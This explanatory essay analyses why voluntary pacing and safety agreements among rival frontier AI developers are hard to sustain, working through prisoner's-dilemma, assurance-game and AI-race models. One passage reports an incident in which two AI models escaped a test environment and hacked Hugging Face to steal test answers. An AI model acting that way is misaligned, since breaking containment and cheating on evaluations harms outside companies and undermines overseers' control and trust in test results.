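# Why voluntary agreements among rival AI developers are hard to keep

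## What would rival AI developers be agreeing to?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and many of their leaders say the speed of this competition is dangerous. Many also say that no company can safely slow down alone. The companies could agree to slow down together, or at least to take the same precautions, without waiting for governments to make them. Such agreements are hard to keep, even when every signatory is sincere, because a company that breaks one can gain on the others.

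### The developers and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In December 2026 the American ones are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). The order at the top changes quickly. On 27 October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Anthropic's best model scored 58 and Google's scored 50. Three weeks later a Google model scored 60 but ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta competes more on price. In that November ranking, only OpenAI, Anthropic and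 Meta had models that no rival outscored at the same cost per task.

SpaceXAI grew out of the merger of Elon Musk's company xAI with SpaceX, according to TMTPost's overview of the American developers, *四位掌权者，四种命运*. In August, SpaceXAI claimed that its Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of the time (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). Its successor, Grok 4.7, followed within six weeks (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

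The leading Chinese developers, among them Moonshot and DeepSeek, are some months behind the American ones, though the exact lag depends on the measure. They publish many of their models as "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached, and put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. For hacking skills, the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, estimates a lag of six to seven months. If an agreement left out the Chinese companies, and the American developers stopped improving their models while Moonshot kept its pace, the Americans would have something like three to seven months before an outsider caught up.

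Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several prizes that AI companies are pursuing at once: talent, the best models, the top test scores, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities) and recursive self-improvement. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, define recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own, and report that some people expect it as early as the summer of 2027. Coming second looks worst in the race for recursive self-improvement. In an ordinary product market, a lead of a few months brings a few good months, but a company whose AI speeds up its own research might turn the same lead into one that nobody can close. Economists call such a lasting gain a first-mover advantage.

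### Possible terms

People who call for "coordination" among developers can mean different things. The most demanding is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Developers could do this without stopping entirely, for example by capping the computing power used in a training run or limiting how much of their own research they hand over to AI.

In September 2026, state lawmakers asked the companies for a pacing agreement, which they called a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. The signers of their request, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), included Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California. According to a press release from the California State Senate, the companies would negotiate the terms jointly and third parties would verify that they kept them. The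 lawmakers wanted the companies to act while governments caught up, and did not offer the framework as a substitute for legislation.

Agreeing to a common minimum of safety testing before release would restrict the companies much less. Each could develop models as fast as it liked, as long as it released them to customers only after they passed the agreed tests. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and Siegler notes that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Rivals could partly check whether a company was complying, because releases are public.

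But a model can do harm before its maker releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule about testing before release would not have applied to that prototype.

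Outside access would close some of that gap by letting independent evaluators examine developers' models during internal use, and perhaps their training plans as well. A pacing agreement would probably need this access too, because developers cannot otherwise tell whether a rival has slowed down. A company would lose confidentiality, however, and its unreleased models and methods are what competitors would most like to see.

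The developers could also agree to tell each other promptly about incidents. If one company's model escaped its test environment, the others could then check their own models. The Hugging Face case suggests how this might help. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and went to the police days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. Sharing such information takes little development time, but it is somewhat embarrassing, and a company can break its promise just by keeping quiet.

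An agreement might therefore hold on incident reports and collapse on pacing, where each company has the most to give up.

### What "voluntary" means

Any of these terms could become law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Companies would have to follow such an agency's orders even if they objected.

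An agreement is voluntary when no court or regulator enforces it, so it lasts only as long as each company prefers keeping it to breaking it. This is true even when outside inspectors verify compliance. An inspector can report a breach, but only the other parties can respond, and often their only option is to leave the agreement too.

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has terms for this situation. Suppose two bakeries on the same street agree to close on Sundays. The bakeries are the players. A player's payoff is what it ends up with after both have chosen, which here is its weekly profit. If both bakeries stay shut, each earns $1,000. If only one opens, it takes some of its neighbour's customers and earns $1,200, and the neighbour earns $700. If both open, they share the same customers, pay an extra day's wages and earn $900 each. Opening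 on Sunday after agreeing to close is defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain on those who keep it.

If one baker stays shut, the other earns $1,200 by opening and $1,000 by staying shut. If one opens, the other earns $900 by opening and $700 by staying shut. Opening is better either way, so both open and earn $900 each, when they could have earned $1,000 each by staying shut. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

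The result depends on the numbers. If each baker valued a free Sunday at more than $200, each would close whatever the neighbour did, and they would need no agreement. Reporters often assume that AI companies are in the bakers' position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, calls that position by its standard name, the prisoner's dilemma. People disagree about whether the companies' payoffs have that pattern.

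### Who bears the risk

Unlike the bakers' rivalry, which doesn't harm outsiders, haste in AI development may harm them a great deal. Economists call harm to people other than whoever causes it an external cost. A developer that hurries keeps the whole gain, in sales and in its lead over rivals, but bears only part of the added risk.

Hugging Face had no stake in OpenAI's test but still had to deal with the break-in, and Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs. The incident also disrupted OpenAI, which cut off its researchers' access to the prototype and, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to pause its own model training. The breach may have had nothing to do with haste, but it shows that one developer's accident can harm other companies.

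An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose there are five developers of equal size. Any one of them can gain $100 million by skipping a month of safety work, but this adds one chance in a thousand of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. The expected cost (the chance multiplied by the damage) is $500 million. Suppose each developer would bear a tenth of this, $50 million, because an accident at one company would bring lawsuits or a public backlash against the whole industry. Everybody else would bear the other half, $250 million.

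A developer that skips the month gains $100 million and bears $50 million of the risk, so it comes out $50 million ahead and has reason to skip. If all five skip, each still gains $100 million but bears $50 million of risk from each of the five, or $250 million in all. Each is then $150 million worse off than if they had all been careful. Yet a developer that went back to being careful alone would lose another $50 million, because it would give up $100 million to reduce its own share of the risk by $50 million.

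An agreement among the five could spare them this outcome. It would do less for the public, because the developers have reason to limit haste only when it costs them more as a group than it earns them. If the gain from skipping the month rose to $300 million, each developer would come out $50 million ahead even when all five hurried. They would then not want an agreement, even though the expected loss to everyone else would be $1.25 billion. This is one reason to doubt that agreements among firms could be enough, even if the firms kept them perfectly.

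### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers ask only that the US government back international work on the technical methods and rules the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", by which they mean AI doing AI research.

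They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now. OpenAI took the same position when it endorsed the statement. In the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

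The signers turned to a government because, according to their statement, each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". A company can resist such pressure, at some loss to itself. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made a stronger claim in a personal comment beside the statement, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

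*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web. The number reached 1,171 on 29 July, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. It then grew slowly, to 1,386 on 19 September. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Later signatories include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

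The signatories agree on less than their number suggests. Danny Sawyer of Google signed but warned that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. A signature also does not commit the signer's employer. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that his chief scientist signed.

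Some critics suspected the large developers of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves.

Sinofsky is right that nothing prevents the companies from stopping. A chief executive can delay a model, and OpenAI did interrupt its training after the Hugging Face breach. The signers answer that a company that stopped alone would bear all the disadvantages of stopping but remove only its own share of the danger, since its rivals would carry on. That is a fair answer to the demand that one company stop by itself, but a weaker defence of waiting for Washington, because the companies could begin by working out terms among themselves.

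John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and one of the best-known signers of the statement, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. He also valued the statement because it helped create common knowledge. Each developer now knows that people at the others see a possible need to coordinate, and knows that the others know this too. Schulman wrote this some weeks before several chief executives called for a slowdown themselves in September 2026. In mid-August, Siegler observed that the companies still had no formal agreement to pause or slow down.

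## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

*Pacing the Frontier* says that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone, and Axios took this to mean that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The same statement fits an assurance game just as well. The difference matters because rivals in an assurance game have much less reason to break an agreement.

### Two games with one difference

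Suppose two frontier developers can each pause or build. Game theorists use a letter for each of the four payoffs a firm could get.

| | The rival pauses | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm pauses** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **The firm builds** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, as in the example of the two bakeries. A firm does better by building, whether or not its rival builds.

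In an assurance game, R > T and P > S, so each firm prefers to pause if the other will, and to build if the other will not. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Neither wants to leave the stag for a rabbit as long as his partner keeps hunting it, but a hunter whose partner has left will catch nothing unless he chases a rabbit too. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase rabbits, because in either case neither hunter gains by changing only his own choice.

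In both games, a firm that pauses alone does worse than one that joins the race (P > S), and both firms would rather pause together than race together (R > P). A firm that knew for certain its rival had paused would take the lead in a prisoner's dilemma (T > R) but would also pause in an assurance game (R > T). "No company can slow down alone" means only that P > S, so it is consistent with either game.

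### How the danger changes the game

In August 2026, a philosophy teacher argued on the forum LessWrong that people are wrong to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. The post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contains a simple model of two rivals, which can be companies or countries. Each can either build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or hold off.

If the winner of the race keeps its AI under control, it gets W and its rival gets −W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, both get D, the payoff from doom, which is a large negative number. If both build superintelligence, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first superintelligence decides the outcome because it can stop any later one. The four payoffs follow.

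- R = 0. If neither builds, nothing changes.
- T = (1 − p)W + pD. A firm that builds alone is sure to come first, and then either wins or brings on doom.
- S = −(1 − p)W + pD. A firm that pauses alone either loses to its rival or suffers the doom that its rival causes.
- P = pD. If both build, each is as likely to win as to lose, so those two terms cancel and only the danger remains.

P is greater than S whenever p is below 1, and R is greater than P because D is negative, so the type of game depends on how R compares with T. R is greater than T when p|D| > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the loss. The rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma when p is below that threshold and an assurance game when it is above.

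The crossover comes at 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In the next table, W is 10 and D is −90.

| | Chance of doom 5% | Chance of doom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| T (builds alone) | 5 | −10 |
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 |
| P (both build) | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (pauses alone) | −14 | −26 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

If building adds a 5% risk, a firm whose rival has paused gains 5 by building. If the added risk is 20%, the firm loses 10 by building, even though it is certain to come first, because the risk outweighs the value of winning.

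The post partly replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a pause could hold only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In the model, the crossover reaches 50% only for someone who thinks doom would be at most as bad as winning would be good.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had made the argument informally for years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace asked why people who feared that someone would build a ruinous machine should hurry to build one first, when they could try to stop anyone from building one. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace pointed out that the AI itself might win the race, in which case rushing could be the losing move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) calls it fair to object that the companies are plainly racing, and say so, but maintains that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". The fact that the companies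 are racing doesn't settle which game they are in, because firms in an assurance game also race when they expect their rivals to.

### How sure of its rival a firm must be

In an assurance game, a firm that wants to keep an agreement to pause may still break it for fear that its rival will. Its decision depends on q, the probability it assigns to its rival pausing. The post does not calculate how high q must be for the firm to pause, but it gives the payoffs needed to do so.

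Building improves a firm's prospects in the race by (1 − p)W whatever the rival does. If the rival has paused, the firm wins outright instead of staying level. If the rival is building, the firm gets an even chance instead of certain defeat. Pausing removes the danger only if the rival pauses too, so its expected benefit is q × p|D|. A firm should therefore pause only if

q ≥ (1 − p)W / (p|D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a firm that puts the chance of doom at 20% needs to be at least 44% confident that its rival will pause before pausing itself. If it puts the chance of doom at 12%, it needs to be 81% confident. Both estimates of doom are above the 10% crossover, so in either case the firm would keep an agreement with a partner it could count on. But at 12%, it should build if it thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the rival is cheating.

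A firm must also guess what its rival thinks of it. Suppose Anthropic trusts Google's intentions but suspects that Google doubts Anthropic's. Anthropic then has reason to expect Google to build as a precaution, which gives Anthropic a reason to build too. Two firms that both want to pause can end up racing this way.

Ash also argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the view of people who fear superintelligence, making it and firing it are the same act. A party that had paused would therefore have no way to retaliate. The severity of losing raises the confidence that a firm needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence at a 20% chance of doom rises from 44% to 62%. As the post correctly notes, the severity of losing does not move the crossover, because a firm deciding whether to betray a paused rival is in no danger of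 losing.

*Racing to Ruin*, a more elaborate model of two competing firms, also makes the outcome depend on trust. According to the summary in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), the firms race until disaster strikes when trust is low. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

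### Whose losses, and whose estimates?

The LessWrong model depends heavily on how large a loss the decision-maker counts. If superintelligence killed everybody, it would kill the chief executives and their families too, so even a selfish executive has reason to treat |D| as enormous. But most accidents would leave the company's managers alive and at worst bankrupt the company. If bankruptcy would cost the owners about as much as winning would gain them, |D| roughly equals W and the crossover returns to about 50%.

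Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a harm may be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, and a company that can't lose more than it can pay will probably give too little weight to the worst cases. They add that people in companies care about more than profit, and that treating companies as if they only seek profit can make them behave that way. Still, the case for calling the race an assurance game is much stronger if the risk is extinction than if it is a disaster the company could survive or walk away from.

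People may also value winning differently. One commenter on the post observed that getting superintelligence quickly could let a person live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who believes that will see a large downside to any pause. The same commenter thought that losing would be less bad if the winner shared most of the loser's values, which is more likely with two American companies than with hostile states.

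When losing the race would do less harm, a firm can pause with less trust in its rival, but it may also stop wanting an agreement. If losing did no harm, a firm facing a 20% chance of doom would need only 29% confidence that its rival would also pause. But if the chance of doom were below about 5%, both firms would prefer racing together to pausing together. The post calls this deadlock, and it could describe companies that expect to prosper even in second place.

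Firms may also disagree about p. Suppose one firm puts the chance of doom at 20% and another puts it at 5%, and both consider doom nine times as bad as winning is good. The optimistic firm builds whatever its rival does. The pessimistic firm would keep an agreement with a partner that shared its estimate. But it can see that the optimistic firm will build, and building too (−18) is better for it than pausing alone (−26), so one optimistic firm is enough to start the race.

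The leaders of the frontier developers seem to disagree about the chance of doom. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have given figures of 10% or more, while Altman has said only that the chance is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero". The post concludes that cooperation should be possible given the chief executives' own views. That conclusion is premature, because a figure of 10% is exactly at the crossover if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and nobody knows what ratio any of them has in mind.

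Pacing also differs from the pause in the model because the firms still build in the end. In the model, both firms stop for good, so the danger vanishes and R is 0. Suppose instead that two firms pause, use the time for safety work that lowers the chance of doom from 20% to 15%, and then race on equal terms. With W at 10 and D at −90, keeping the agreement is worth −13.5 to each firm and breaking it is worth −10, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

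With these payoffs, a firm would prefer to keep the agreement only if the pause brought the chance of doom below about 11%. This seems to me the most serious weakness in applying the model to companies, because nobody can promise that a few months of safety work would cut the danger nearly in half.

Changing a different assumption strengthens the case for pausing. The model lets only the winner's AI do harm, but in a comment under the post, its author considers what happens if the loser's AI could also escape control and cause doom. A second project then adds danger of its own, so a firm makes the world safer by pausing even while its rival builds. If each AI has the same chance of causing doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does once that chance exceeds about 11%. If the loser's unsafe AI would cause doom only half the time,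 the threshold rises to about 22%. Above these thresholds, a firm has reason to slow down alone, so the companies' main excuse for not doing so no longer holds.

### The case for the dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two states and assume that one or the other is certain to develop AGI. Each state chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

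The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a state expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. It equals the increase in the state's chance of being first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If c is larger than this gain, the states are in a coordination game, with the same pattern of payoffs as an assurance game.

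Suppose that first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and that a state that holds back alone has a 20% chance of coming first. The left side is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. If haste by either state lowers each state's payoff by 10, a state gets 74 by accelerating alone and 60 if both hold back, so it accelerates. If haste lowers each payoff by 30, accelerating alone yields 54, so a state holds back if it trusts its rival. By the same reasoning as in the LessWrong model, it would need to be 80% sure that the rival will hold back too.

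Despite their titles, the two works largely agree that the type of game depends on whether the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. They differ on what restraint can achieve. In the LessWrong post, rivals can avoid superintelligence altogether, while in the RAND paper, states can only make its arrival less dangerous.

For most agreements that companies might sign, the RAND assumption is closer to the truth. A common testing standard or a slower pace would remove only part of the danger, so a firm should compare the advantage of being first with that part alone. It would also count only its own share of the harm. The advantage may be very large if AI starts to improve itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the LessWrong post quotes on the rivalry between the United States and China, feared that being months behind could mean being left behind for good. If chief executives believe the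 same about their companies, A − B is huge and a modest reduction in risk won't outweigh it.

None of this makes a dilemma inevitable. Abraham and colleagues list several ways their model could mislead. The second state might profit from the first one's work, which would reduce the advantage of being first. A hasty developer might have a minor accident, provoke a public backlash and lose time. The model also leaves out companies as players, and its single-round version leaves out repeated dealings, which can support cooperation. Another RAND paper about the United States and China, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

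The companies are probably in a prisoner's dilemma over modest precautions against dangers that each considers small or distant. They could be in an assurance game over a specific step that they all thought might be fatal, such as letting AI design its own successors unsupervised, provided that an agreement would actually prevent that step.

### What the leaders say they would do

Many public statements by AI executives are compatible with either game. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that pacing is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. That means R is greater than P, which is true in both games. An executive who claims to be in an assurance game also has to say that the company would stay paused even with a clear chance to get ahead.

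Hassabis and Amodei came closer to saying this in a session at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good but said it "would require some coordination". Amodei expected very powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did, but said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timetable. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

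The same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026, quoting Robert Wright's newsletter). Taken at face value, their statements suggest that Hassabis and Amodei both see themselves in an assurance game with each other. But Amodei expressed confidence about only one rival, and he did not explain how the two of them would bring in OpenAI, Meta or Musk's company.

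The most explicit commitment came from Anthropic in June 2026, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in its article *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic therefore ranks R above T for itself. Favaro and Clark also warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that carried on while others paused could inherit the lead. That puts T above R for at least some of Anthropic's rivals.

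This is consistent, since companies can have different payoffs. But if every company believes it would keep an agreement and the others would be tempted to cheat, they will all build. Favaro and Clark therefore insist on verification. They also argue that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change who was ahead.

OpenAI took a different position that week, arguing in a report that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). That leaves open what OpenAI would do if its rivals paused.

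Such statements are weak evidence about the companies' real payoffs. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits from promising to pause if others do, because it does best if they believe the promise and stop while it carries on. Rivals would learn more from an offer to admit inspectors, since a firm that planned to cheat would have good reason not to make one.

### What would make cooperation more attractive

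Askell and colleagues identify five factors that give a company more reason to cooperate. By cooperating they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, while still competing in other ways. A company should cooperate if

q × R + (1 − q) × S > q × T + (1 − q) × P.

The left side is the expected payoff from cooperating and the right side is the expected payoff from defecting. Each factor changes one term.

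| Factor | What it changes | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises q | Companies show one another what they intend and what they are doing |
| Shared upside | Raises R | Customers pay more for safer products |
| Low exposure | Raises S | A careful company keeps those customers even if its rival hurries |
| Low advantage | Lowers T | Courts make a company pay for harm caused by rushing ahead |
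| Shared downside | Lowers P | Regulators fine every company that neglects safety |

Trust alone cannot sustain an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma. If a company's payoff from defecting while its rival cooperates (T) is greater than its payoff from mutual cooperation (R), it defects even when it is certain that its rival will cooperate. Trust begins to matter only once R rises or T falls enough that T no longer exceeds R.

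In the earlier example with a 5% chance of doom, a firm gained 5 by building while its rival paused. If customers and courts together impose a cost of 6 on any firm that builds, T falls from 5 to −1. That is below R, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game. A firm still needs to be 78% confident that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. If the cost rises to 9, it needs only 11% confidence.

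Some conditions in the industry make cooperation harder in more than one way. When the leading companies are closely matched, as they were in late 2026, a company gains more by defecting, so its rivals trust it less. Disagreement about risk has a similar effect, because a cautious company expects a less cautious one to defect and fears the consequences more.

The more trust a company shows in a rival, the more reason the rival has to trust it in return, and suspicion can build in the same way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation is a matter of degree and that a company may neglect safety without meaning to defect. Its rivals may not be able to tell this mistake from a deliberate breach. In an assurance game, where each company cooperates only while it expects the others to, such a misunderstanding could be enough to restart the race.

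## How much safety will a developer give up to be first?

In RAND's model of the race, a state either hurries or holds back. A company can also hurry by degrees. It can test a new model for six weeks instead of eight, or let AI agents run its experiments with a little less supervision. Each cut makes the company slightly more likely both to finish first and to cause an accident. How much safety it gives up depends on how much a cut helps it finish first and how much it minds coming second.

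### Two teams and one prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and µ, with every level equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, since no other team builds an AI.

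A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own skill or any other team's. A team considering a small cut in its safety, ε, must weigh two effects.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
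- If the team was going to win anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. With n equally careful teams, each wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

Each team keeps cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team's payoff is 0.25. If both took every precaution, each would still win half the time without any risk of disaster, so each would get 0.5.

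The two teams would therefore gain by promising each other complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate the payoff from breaking such a promise, but it follows from their assumptions. If one team keeps the promise, the other does best by cutting its safety to 82%. It then wins two times in three and raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.54, while the honest team's payoff falls to 0.33. The honest team's best reply is to cut its own safety to 70%, the other team's best reply to that is 62%, and so on until both reach 50%. The first breach gains little, but the cuts that follow leave both teams with half the payoff they would get by keeping the promise.

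### Skill, enmity, numbers and information

The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The first row is the two-team race with e = 1 and µ = 1, and each other row changes one thing.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
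| **Half the enmity (e = 0.5)** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When skill matters more, a team gains less by dropping precautions. Developers have little control over how much skill matters, because that depends mostly on the technology, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less. They see more room to reduce enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

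More teams usually mean more danger. Each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so each is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The model has an exception when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

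Surprisingly, teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows its skill is low also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everybody knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. At e = 1, the leader has to be able to beat a runner-up that drops every precaution, so its safety level equals the size of its lead. With a rival right behind, it takes almost no precautions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy, because the firms in its model can respond when they see a rival speed up.

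Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 are nearer to the last column because testers rank their released models within days, although the companies' unreleased models remain hidden.

The 67% in the first row is also based on the assumption that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster (e = 1). That seems wrong for a chief executive who fears extinction. If teams considered losing only a tenth as bad as a disaster, the risk when everyone's skill is known would fall from 67% to about 10%. A company for which a disaster would mean only bankruptcy might be closer to e = 1, since losing its customers to a rival could also bankrupt it.

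### When firms divide a budget

In that model, luck determines a team's skill, and the team can have as much safety as it is willing to wait for. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide limited resources between speed and safety, so computing power used to reach AGI sooner is not available for making it safe.

Even if the industry's total money and computing power stay the same, dividing them among more competing firms leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

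Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger makes the expected value negative, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical level.

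A firm can therefore sincerely warn of danger while racing. According to the same article, a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors should then slow down too. But the competitors have to believe the commitment, and an announcement the firm could reverse next month may not persuade them.

### Moving first because the rival might

Fudenberg and Koh point out that in both models each firm decides only once. A real developer can hold back a finished AI system, watch its rivals and decide again next week. It may then release the system early for fear that a rival will release first, which economists call preemption.

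*The Suicide Region* (David Tan, December 2025) applies the idea to a two-player race for AGI. The value of AGI, V, changes over time, and each player decides when to deploy. AGI stays under control with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it escapes control, both players lose D. Deploying first costs I, and the player who comes second gets a share S of the value. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) writes the two payoffs compactly.

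- First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares coming first with coming second. Coming first is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But a player expects to gain from deploying only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which depends on D. Tan calls the range between those two values the suicide region. There, a player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by letting the other go first.

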